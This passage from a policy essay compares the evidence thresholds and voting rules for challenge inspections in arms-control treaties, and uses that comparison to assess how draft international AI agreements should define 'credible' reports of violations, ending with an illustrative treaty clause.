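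The Council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. A request based on one thin report could be weak without being any of these. In the earlier example, a single good report left a 9% chance of a violation. Under this convention, a state with a case like that should probably get its inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, it would need 30 governments to vote for an inspection that would most likely find no violation.

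The rules also differ on whether the accused state may answer first. Some test-ban negotiators wanted to require an explanation before any vote and have technical experts assess it. Chalmers and Wingo name Israel, India and Pakistan among the supporters of mandatory clarification. Other negotiators objected that some traces of an explosion fade quickly, so a state could ruin an inspection by prolonging the discussion. The final treaty lets clarification and the inspection request proceed in parallel. The director general immediately asks the accused state for an explanation, and the state has 72 hours to reply. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the inspection request, whether or not the state has replied. If the Council approves, inspectors must arrive in the country within six days of the inspection request.

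Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state may have as little as 12 hours' notice before an inspection team arrives at its border. States should try to resolve doubts through consultation first, but they don't have to, and the Executive Council's deliberations can't delay the team.

Governments make the final judgement under both treaties. The test-ban staff collect and analyse data, and each state decides what the data mean. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, the staff may not recommend or state any conclusion about whether a country has complied. Chemical inspectors report facts and assess how far the accused country cooperated. The Council then considers whether there was a violation.

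### What happens to a state that abuses the process

A government could request an inspection to see inside a rival's laboratory or to embarrass the rival. The test-ban treaty has three penalties for this. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can make the requesting government pay for the staff's preparations, or suspend that government's right to request inspections or to serve on the Council. The Council can impose these penalties without going to the conference of all the parties.

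A request that gets 25 votes fails, but the state that made it risks a penalty only if the Council rejected it because it was frivolous or abusive. This matters because most justified inspections may find nothing. If officials inspect every site with a 9% chance of a violation, they will find no violation at about ten out of eleven. A council that judged requests by their results would punish states for acting on reasonable evidence.

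The Chemical Weapons Convention also separates these questions. After an inspection, the Council considers whether there was a violation and, separately, whether the accuser abused its right to request the inspection. The only penalty the Convention mentions specifically for abuse is payment of some of the inspection's costs. The Council examines whether the accuser should pay, but this would be a minor expense for a large government.

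The treaty that makes inspections harder to start also has the tougher penalties for bad requests, even though the chemical convention's red-light rule makes such requests more likely. The chemical convention relies more on limiting the damage. The accused state may protect sensitive installations and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that still lets them do their job. States have less reason to request an abusive inspection if it would reveal little.

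Neither set of penalties clearly applies to the original source of bad information. A government could pass forged documents to an ally and let the ally make the request. If the ally believed the documents were real, it would have acted in good faith, and the first government would not have requested anything.

### Nuclear inspectors and the words "not adequate"

States' safeguards agreements with the IAEA mostly follow a 1971 model. They allow the Agency to make a special inspection if it considers the information made available by the state "not adequate" to fulfil its responsibilities. That information includes the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections. The clause does not mention satellites, informants or foreign governments, and someone reading it narrowly could conclude that evidence from them is irrelevant.

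The Board of Governors rejected that reading in its February 1992 compromise on outside information. It also reaffirmed the Agency's right to make special inspections, though it expected them to be rare. Outside information fits the old wording because it can show that a state's own account is inadequate. If a photograph shows a large building at a nuclear complex that the state has never explained, the Agency can't be sure that the state's declaration is complete.

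The Board did this by interpreting existing agreements, so no parliament had to ratify a new text. Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues (1995), in *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control*, considered this as one of three ways to strengthen safeguards, along with relying on the Agency's statute and negotiating new model agreements. Interpreting agreements is quick, but it can't give the Agency a power that their text doesn't support. A special inspection still begins with consultations, and the state is supposed to agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the Board can declare the matter essential and urgent and call on the state to comply, as it did with North Korea in 1993.

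Gualtieri and colleagues also discuss an expert group's advice that the Agency borrow from the chemical convention's challenge inspections. The group's options included letting states demand inspections themselves and making special inspections impossible to refuse. Governments adopted neither. In 1997 the Board approved a model for an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, often on 24 hours' notice, but binds only the states that accept it. The Agency still decides whether to ask for access, which is one reason the agreements need no penalty for abusive requests by other states. They also set no formal penalty for a government that hands over false information.

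### Investigations under revisable rules

The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks under a procedure that countries never had to ratify as a treaty. In 1987 the General Assembly asked him to look into any member state's report of such an attack. Experts then wrote guidelines on what a report should contain and how investigators should take samples and interview witnesses. The Assembly endorsed the guidelines in 1990, and experts updated the technical appendices in 2007.

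The guidelines let the Secretary-General choose among reports. Governments told him of 16 alleged attacks in Syria in 2013, and his investigators found enough credible information to pursue seven. Without a treaty, however, investigators generally need the host government's consent to enter. The Syrian government had itself asked for an investigation of one incident, but negotiations over access still took months. The mandate was also limited to whether someone had used chemical weapons, so the team did not formally name a culprit.

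The Convention against Torture sets a short test for opening an inquiry, and the committee that applies the test writes its own rules. Under Article 20, the Committee against Torture, which has ten independent experts, can open an inquiry if it receives "reliable information" that appears to contain "well-founded indications" of systematic torture in a member country. Article 20 does not restrict who may send the information, and human-rights groups often send it.

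The treaty doesn't explain how to tell whether information is reliable. The committee's rules of procedure let it check the information and its sources, and ask governments, organisations and individuals for more. The committee also had to decide what the treaty's vague term "systematic" meant, and did so in its inquiry on Turkey, which it made public in 1993. It described torture as systematic when cases were habitual, widespread and deliberate in at least a considerable part of the country.

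The states accepted this discretion partly because the committee has little power over them. It must invite the accused state to respond and seek its cooperation throughout. Its members can visit only if the government agrees, and the proceedings are confidential, although the committee may later publish a summary. A country can also opt out of Article 20 when it joins the convention. Governments might have demanded a stricter test of the evidence if the committee could enter without their consent.

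Even the detailed test-ban treaty leaves much to later rules. Adding a new monitoring technology to the network requires an amendment, which any single party can defeat by voting against it. But changing the number of stations takes only a simpler procedure, and the staff's operational manuals need only the approval of the treaty's governing bodies. Article IV therefore fixes the kinds of evidence in the text, while experts can still update the instructions for a seismograph.

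However, tasks that negotiators leave for later may never be finished. Under Article IV, states should "whenever possible" make "every effort" to clarify their concerns, a compromise that leaves both phrases open to dispute. In 2002 a working group began drafting guidelines and template letters for this process, but according to Chalmers and Wingo, it shelved the work a year later and hadn't returned to it by 2024.

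### How the two MIRI drafts vote

Scher and colleagues write that they modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their draft keeps its broad right to request an inspection. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects, whereas the draft requires every member of the Executive Council to agree.

The United States and China, the Council's first two members, can therefore each block inspections of their own sites, and the draft doesn't require an accused member to recuse itself. The chemical convention's rule against voting in one's own case would work only if the Council had other members. If China asked to inspect an American site and neither country could vote, nobody would be left to decide. If only the accused country couldn't vote, China could approve its own request.

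The Council can expand, but consensus gives each new member the same veto. In a Council of ten, any member could block an inspection of itself or an ally. Scher and colleagues want few members because this keeps the agreement flexible and reflects where power over AI lies. They also expect the two governments to watch each other independently, which gives some protection when the Council is deadlocked.

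The parallel draft on the If Anyone Builds It website requires a majority instead. Its Article III creates a Council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each has one vote and the permanent members have no veto, so a majority could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over the host's objection. The accused country can still vote, but its one vote won't normally decide the outcome.

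The draft doesn't specify whether the majority is of all members or of those who vote. An inspection would need eight votes in the first case and as few as six in the second, since ten members make a quorum. The same article requires a majority of "members present and voting" for changes to technical definitions, so a lawyer could argue that the different wording for inspections means they need eight. The test-ban negotiators avoided this problem by writing the required number of votes, 30, into the treaty.

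The two drafts otherwise handle evidence in much the same way. Both require "credible information" for an inspection, but neither defines the term or lists, in its articles on inspections, what a request must contain. The verification body's staff can bring a case to the Council through their own analysis, which the test-ban and chemical treaties don't allow, so the engineer wouldn't need a government to sponsor her.

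In both drafts, the articles on the Council and on inspections contain no penalty for abusive requests. This matters less under consensus, because the target can block a request if it sits on the Council, or try to persuade a member to block it if it doesn't. Under the majority rule, a bloc of eight could use all 20 inspections allowed each year against one rival without risking a specific penalty.

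Both drafts let the director general make some urgent changes immediately, for up to 30 days. This power covers the training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. It doesn't cover the evidence needed for an inspection. The director general can propose protocols on that subject, but the majority draft requires the Council to approve them, and the other draft lets any Council member veto them.

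### How often anyone has used these powers

The table compares the rules. For the MIRI drafts, the last column refers only to their articles on the Council and on inspections.

| Instrument | Who can start the process | What information counts | Who decides | Penalty for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | A state party | Network data and lawful national technical means | 30 of 51 Council members must approve | Costs, or loss of the right to request inspections or sit on the Council |
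| Chemical Weapons Convention | A state party | All appropriate information | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council object | Possibly costs |
| IAEA special inspection | The Agency | Anything showing that the state's information is "not adequate" | The Agency, then the Board if the state refuses | None |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | A UN member state | Reports of possible use, assessed under guidelines | The Secretary-General | None |
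| Convention against Torture, Article 20 | Anyone with information | "Reliable information" with "well-founded indications" | A committee of ten experts | None |
| MIRI draft, consensus version | A party or the staff | "Credible information" | Every Council member must agree | None |
| MIRI draft, majority version | A party or the staff | "Credible information" | A majority of a 15-member Council | None |

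No state can request an inspection under the test-ban treaty until the treaty enters into force, although its staff have practised inspections in field exercises. Chalmers and Wingo cite the US National Academy of Sciences, which conceded that the treaty's Council might demand so much evidence that it never ordered an inspection. The chemical convention, in force since 1997, makes an inspection much easier to obtain, but no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection.

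The bodies with looser tests of evidence have done more investigating than the two councils with exact voting rules, though they also mostly depended on the consent of the country concerned. The IAEA has invoked its right to special inspections twice. Romania's new government invited one in 1992, and North Korea refused the other in 1993. Later disputes, including one over two Iranian sites in 2020, went through the additional protocol. The Secretary-General's investigators worked on the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s, on Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992, and on Syria in 2013. The Committee against Torture has published the results of about ten inquiries.

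A challenge inspection needs hardly any support, so the voting rules alone do not explain why the power has gone unused. A government that requests one has to reveal some of its evidence and may provoke a request against itself. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused has cleaned the site, the accused can present their report as proof of innocence. The threat of an inspection may also have deterred violations, but there is little evidence of how well the power would work because it has not been used.

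States have preferred to ask questions privately. According to Chalmers and Wingo, Britain told the other parties in 2003 that it had raised omissions and anomalies in several countries' chemical declarations through confidential talks, without formally invoking Article IX. Some governments corrected their declarations or invited British officials to visit a site. In other cases, accurate records of past activities no longer existed, and Britain accepted that it would never be completely sure.

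This approach didn't work with Russia. In 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England with Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain demanded an explanation through diplomatic channels. Russia denied having any undeclared chemical weapons and complained that Britain should have invoked Article IX and supplied "material evidence".

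Three years later, 45 states did invoke Article IX, over the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW had already confirmed that the poison was a Novichok agent. The 45 asked Russia what it had done to investigate and what it had found, but did not directly ask whether the Russian state was responsible. Russia called their suspicions "far-fetched" and questioned whether anyone had poisoned Navalny with Novichok. Any of the 45 could then have asked for a challenge inspection, but none is known to have done so.

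## Whether an AI agreement should define credible reports in its text

The drafters of an AI agreement could leave "credible" undefined, as both MIRI drafts do, define it in the treaty, or have the verification body define it in rules it can revise. They have to decide how exact the criteria should be and how hard it should be to change them. These questions are easy to confuse because people tend to think of treaty text as exact and procedure as flexible.

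Even vague wording can be almost impossible to amend once it is in a treaty, but a body can keep very exact criteria in rules that it revises often. The MIRI draft does this for training methods. Under Article IV, a training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, which the technical body maintains and can change.

### When exact rules are worth writing

In 1992 the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared how much work rules and standards take. Lawmakers settle what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before anyone acts. A judge or official settles what a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, requires afterwards. Lawmakers work out which speeds are too dangerous once, when they set the limit, while under the standard drivers and judges have to work it out in every case. Rules therefore tend to take less work when many similar cases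 arise, and standards when cases are rare and differ from each other.

The number of cases needed to justify an exact rule is roughly:

break-even cases = extra cost of writing the rule / cost it saves in each case

Suppose that experts need 500 more days to write detailed criteria than a general phrase, and that the criteria save the staff five days on each report. The body would then make up the extra drafting time after 100 reports. If changes in AI make the criteria obsolete after two years, the body would have to assess at least 50 reports a year to make up that time.

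Nuclear inspectors easily reach numbers like that. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. An AI body might receive enough reports to justify exact rules for sorting them. It would order far fewer challenge inspections, and ideally a military strike would never happen. On cost alone, then, the criteria should be least exact for the most serious decisions, because those are the rarest.

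This is a problem for people who want binding criteria because they fear a strike on weak evidence. But they mainly want to restrain powerful governments, and the formula doesn't account for abuse of power. The formula still suggests what kind of restraint the agreement should contain. The text can set a demanding standard for using force and say who applies it, without listing every kind of evidence that might meet it.

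### The case for binding criteria

Supporters of binding criteria can argue that states will accept intrusive inspections only if they can predict what will trigger one. The War on the Rocks article cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses a rival could exploit in a war. An inspector checking how a data centre used its chips might learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing capacity, or which sites do military work. In the article's hypothetical agreement, both sides decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. A government might be more willing to sign if it also knew that a newspaper rumour couldn't trigger an inspection.

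The best reply is that states fear what inspectors will see, and a definition of good evidence wouldn't ease that fear. The article's own remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Earlier treaties also count against the premise. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires only "all appropriate information", and 193 states have joined. This shows that states will accept short-notice inspections without exact criteria, at least when they can protect unrelated secrets. The nuclear test ban has a closed list of evidence and still isn't in force, but its troubles have little to do with that list, so it doesn't show that exact criteria put states off.

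Another argument for defining "credible" is that the strongest members would otherwise decide what it means. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* makes a similar point about American law, arguing that the threshold for government action against an AI model should be "as clear-cut and black-and-white as possible" because officials can exploit grey areas.

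In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* says the episode raised questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could review it. The same questions would arise about a whole country's data centres if a council could act on "credible information" without giving its reasons.

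However, somebody still has to apply a definition, and in the MIRI draft that is the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A report could satisfy the most exact definition ever written and still not bring inspectors to Tennessee or Inner Mongolia. A number can also make a law look more precise than it is about evidence. The Cato article points to a draft bill by Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage. That settles how much harm matters, but not how sure officials must be that a model will cause it. Better voting rules, written reasons and an outside review would probably restrain strong states more than a definition would. (The Cato article itself wants the government to have to defend a shutdown in front of a judge.)

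Binding criteria are also much harder to revise under political pressure, because they are part of the ratified text. If the standard for a strike were only a procedural rule, a frightened council might lower it overnight in a crisis. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and Scher and colleagues note that nobody has ever amended it.

The obvious objection is that a definition has no effect if the treaty containing it is never ratified. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told the podcast host Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. That takes two-thirds of the senators voting, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got less than half in 1999. Harris expects a deal only after an AI disaster, when Trump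 and Xi meet directly. A text written in those circumstances would probably be short, and negotiators would have little time to argue about anonymous sources.

Even ratified text gives limited protection. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and in 1992 the IAEA's Board changed what its inspectors could rely on by reinterpreting existing agreements. Text that is hard to change also makes mistakes hard to correct. The argument for putting definitions in the agreement is strongest for the few provisions that governments will be most tempted to weaken in a panic, such as the standard for using force, and weak for a list of document types.

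Someone who expects China to cheat on an AI agreement should want a text that makes it easy to send inspectors on a defector's word and hard for China to stop them. Some sceptics instead reject binding rules altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it expects the United States to obey the rules and intends to break them itself. If they are right, a limit on training would restrain only the side that complied. Criteria for reports are different, because the verification body, rather than the country suspected of cheating, would apply them.

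### The case for procedural rules

Supporters of procedural rules note that the signs of AI training change faster than governments amend treaties. Reinforcement learning has already made much of training look like ordinary use. The meaning of a chip count could change too. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a plan to stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. Some would have an approved model's parameters built into the hardware. If governments adopted this plan, 100,000 new chips in an undeclared hall would no longer suggest a training run, and a treaty that treated them as evidence of one would be wrong.

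Negotiators move slowly. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia objected. Since every member had to agree, the talks ended with two more years to draft proposals that may turn out to be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Updating a list in an existing treaty might be easier, because those countries disagreed about whether to have binding rules at all, but it would still be slow if every member had a veto.

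The principles for judging a source change little as technology develops. The International Court of Justice's 1986 warning about reports that share one source applied 14 years later to the Iraqi informant known as Curveball, and it will apply to leaked training logs too. A treaty could safely require officials to ask whether a source had direct knowledge, whether two reports have separate origins and whether anyone can check the claim. Only the answers depend on technical details, such as how much a power reading reveals or which chips can train a model.

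A closed list also excludes evidence that nobody foresaw. A drafter in 2020 would probably not have thought to include transcripts of AI agents' reasoning, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on them in 2026. A list modelled on the test-ban treaty's would exclude the engineer as well.

A defender of the list could answer that it is sometimes meant to exclude evidence, because some states will sign only if a rival's secret intelligence can't count against them. A list that ends with "and any other relevant evidence" won't reassure those states. This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to how the evidence is used. A government might accept secret intelligence as a reason to ask a question or inspect a building if that intelligence could never support a finding against it. A treaty can set this limit without banning any kind of source.

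Finally, forgers can use published criteria to work out what evidence to fake. If forgeries made convincing reports about innocent sites four times as common, the likelihood ratio would fall from the earlier 20 to 5, and one such report would imply a 2.5% chance of a violation instead of 9%.

This is a good argument for secrecy but a weak one for using procedural rules, because bodies normally publish those too. If the AI body kept its rules secret, it would invite the complaint Russia made about the IAEA, that the staff choose what to believe and the members have to trust them. Security engineers have a better approach, which is to design systems that stay secure even when an attacker knows how they work. A forger who knows that the staff will compare an invoice with the manufacturer's ledger still has to tamper with the ledger. The staff can publish that test and keep secret which deliveries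 they will check.

### Annexes and simplified amendment

Some treaties compromise by putting technical material in annexes that are easier to change than the main text. The usual example is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article XV, a majority of all parties must vote for an amendment to the main text at a special conference, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

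Administrative and technical changes to the annexes follow a simpler path, and no parliament has to ratify them. The director general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council has 90 days to recommend for or against it. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days later. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

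These periods add up to 14 months even if nobody objects. Adding Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals took about 20 months, from a proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands in October 2018 until the change took effect in June 2020. That was quick for a treaty, and probably quick enough to keep up with chemistry. But in 20 months a company could build a large data centre on empty land and train several models in it.

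The convention's negotiators also excluded challenge inspections from the simplified procedure for making changes. Part X of the Verification Annex sets out what an inspection request must contain, and Article XV bars changes to Part X by that procedure. Apparently the negotiators trusted later officials to update a list of chemicals, but not the rules that bring foreign inspectors into a state at short notice. Scher and colleagues suggest adding the convention's distinction between amendments and technical changes to their own draft. If they copied Article XV whole, the flexibility they want would not extend to the rules on inspection requests.

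The MIRI draft's own method is faster because, under Article III, the technical body's proposals pass unless they are vetoed in the Executive Council. The body's staff could write criteria for credible reports within weeks if neither the United States nor China objected. But either country could block a rule that made it easier to act on anonymous reports from its own engineers.

Changing the treaty itself is almost as easy, provided the two governments agree. Article XIV requires an amendment for any fundamental revision, but an amendment needs only the consensus of the Executive Council, which at first has two members. Other parties, such as France or Brazil, could recommend an amendment and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues call the amendment requirement a high bar that needs "substantial support from the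 parties", yet the United States and China could quickly weaken the standard for force without any other party's agreement. In this draft, then, moving a criterion from the rules into the text gives smaller states almost no extra protection.

The parallel draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website lets a conference of all the parties, with one vote each, adopt and revise annexes on the Council's recommendation. The conference meets at least once a year, so criteria in an annex could keep up with the technology reasonably well. The countries most likely to face an inspection would also have a say in those criteria.

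With better monitoring, less would depend on how an agreement defines credible reports. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If that works for declared developers, third-party reports will matter most for sites that no auditor knows about, where officials have the least other evidence to check them against.

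### Four designs and three reports

The drafters have at least four options. A closed list would admit only certain kinds of evidence, such as the body's own measurements, sales and customs records, and intelligence whose underlying data the accuser hands over. A general standard would require "reliable information" and leave the body to write rules for judging it, much as the Committee against Torture does. A political vote would leave "credible" undefined and let a majority of the Council decide whether a report qualifies. A split design would put rights, deadlines, votes and the standards for grave measures in the agreement's text, and leave the rating of sources to the body's rules.

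Suppose an anonymous employee gives the address of a hall with 10,000 undeclared chips, sends no documents and can't be reached again. If such a report has a likelihood ratio of 5, the chance of a violation is about 2.5%, just above the invented 2% threshold for an inspection. With a closed list, the staff could use the address only to look for customs records, which wouldn't exist if someone had smuggled the chips. With a general standard, they could also examine satellite images of the building. If enough cooling for 10,000 chips is four times as likely to be found when the report is true, finding it raises the chance to 9%. But after a wave of hoaxes, the body might rewrite its rules to ignore anonymous reports, and a general standard wouldn't prevent that. The split design would guarantee that the staff assess the report, while the rules would decide how much it counts. The result of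 a political vote would depend largely on how many allies the accused country has.

Next, suppose the United States tells the body that China has a hidden hall at a certain address, but refuses to say how it knows. A closed list would force the United States to either expose its source or drop the accusation. A general standard would let the staff test the address, but they might also give a powerful government's word too much weight, since nothing in the text forbids it. In a political vote, the Council would mostly be deciding whether it trusts the United States. In the split design, the briefing can lead to an inspection but can't support a finding while the methods stay secret. If inspectors then count 10,000 chips, the finding can rest on their count, so the United States doesn't have to reveal its methods.

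As a final example, suppose an analyst estimates in a published report that a company owns 50,000 AI chips, and the company has declared 40,000. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true number is between about 36,000 and 70,000, so the declaration may be accurate. A declaration of 10,000 chips would be hard to reconcile with the estimate. A closed list would exclude the estimate but admit any sales records behind it. Under a general standard or the split design, the rules could require the staff to obtain the analyst's method and margin of error, and to find out whether the chips can train models. Delegates in a political vote might consider only that the estimate is higher than the declaration.

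| Report | Closed list | General standard with rules | Undefined word and a vote | Split design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous employee, no documents | A lead at most | Depends on the current rules | Depends on the accused's allies | Staff must assess it |
| Rival's briefing, methods withheld | Excluded | Staff may rate it too highly | Depends on trust in the accuser | Can lead to an inspection but not a finding |
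| Published chip count | Excluded, unless its sources qualify | Staff check method and margin | The headline may decide | Staff check method and margin |

The split design does best on the first two reports and no better than a general standard on the third. This comparison somewhat overstates the split design's merits, because it assumes that the staff are competent and honest. If they aren't, a closed list has an advantage because it leaves them less to decide.

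### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own illustration of the split design. It assumes a Council of 15 members, like the one in the parallel MIRI draft.

> **Reports from third parties**
>
> 1. Anyone may report a possible breach to the Technical Body. The Body shall record every report, protect the sender, and remove identifying details before it shares a report with any government.
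>
> 2. Within 48 hours the Body shall assess the report under its Rules of Assessment. For each alleged breach, it shall tell the Council how likely the breach is, how many separate origins the evidence has, and what it has checked.
>
> 3. If the Body considers that a breach is a realistic possibility and that an inspection could test it, the inspection shall go ahead unless ten members of the Council vote against it within 24 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The host shall give access within a further 24 hours.
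>
> 4. The Council may find a breach only if inspectors have confirmed it or clear evidence from at least two separate origins proves it. Evidence that the Body has not been able to examine does not count. The accused shall first receive a summary of the case and have five days to reply.
>
> 5. No party may use force under this agreement without conclusive evidence of a grave and imminent danger that no slower measure would prevent. The party shall deposit that evidence with the Body before it acts.
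>
> 6. The Body may revise its Rules of Assessment. A revision takes effect after 30 days unless a majority of the Council objects, and does not apply to cases already open. The Rules may not alter paragraphs 1 to 5.

The clause contains no list of sources and no rating scale. The rules would cover which kinds of source tend to be reliable, how to test a document, what a power reading can show, and how to recognise when two reports have the same origin. The staff could change any of this within a month, but not during a case, so nobody could tighten the rules on witnesses just after a witness had accused a friendly government.

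The text uses words such as "clear" and "conclusive" for the grave decisions, without percentages, because the earlier thresholds of 90% and 97% depend on invented costs and governments would never agree on the real ones. Someone still has to interpret these words, but they are ranked by strength, whereas the MIRI drafts use "credible" for both an inspection and a strike. Reviewers would also have the deposited evidence, so they could judge the decision by what the state knew at the time.

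The deadlines add up to four days between the engineer's report and the inspectors' arrival at the hall. A training run at the MIRI draft's limit takes about three days on 10,000 chips, so it might well have finished before they arrived. They would be more likely to find the chips, since a company needs time to remove 10,000 of them unnoticed.

### What each side would still object to

People who want the agreement's text to define credible reports in full would say that the clause only moves the discretion to the staff. The Technical Body decides whether a breach is "a realistic possibility", and if it decides that one is, paragraph 3 nearly always leads to an inspection. A director general who owed political favors could call one report realistic and a similar one unrealistic. The Council would see the reasons but not the names behind them, so Russia could still make a milder version of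 its complaint. A published record of the staff's accuracy would take years to become informative.

People who prefer procedure would object to paragraph 4 because some cases will only ever have one witness. If a company has removed the chips and wiped the logs before inspectors arrive, the Council can't find a breach even if the engineer told the truth about everything. Requiring two origins would also encourage forgers to supply two. Both criticisms are fair. The drafters would have to accept that some guilty states will escape a finding, in exchange for a lower risk of condemning innocent ones on a single person's word.

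Supporters of the MIRI draft would probably object most to paragraph 5. They would say that if superintelligence could kill everyone, a state that waits for conclusive evidence may not get it until the catastrophe happens. Paragraph 5 wouldn't physically stop a government that believed this from attacking. But in the MIRI draft, the other parties promise in advance to tolerate necessary and proportionate strikes based on "credible evidence", while under paragraph 5, a government that attacked on less than conclusive evidence would have to defend itself without the treaty's protection. That seems reasonable, since the government would be starting a war on a suspicion.

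The United States and China would object to losing their vetoes, which is the most likely reason for the clause to fail. No wording about evidence can make either government admit inspectors against its will. If both insisted on a veto, the drafters could require the staff to send their assessment to every party whenever either country used its veto. Other governments would then know, for example, that China or the United States had refused a visit to a site where the staff put the chance of a violation at 67%, and they could weigh the refusal itself as evidence.
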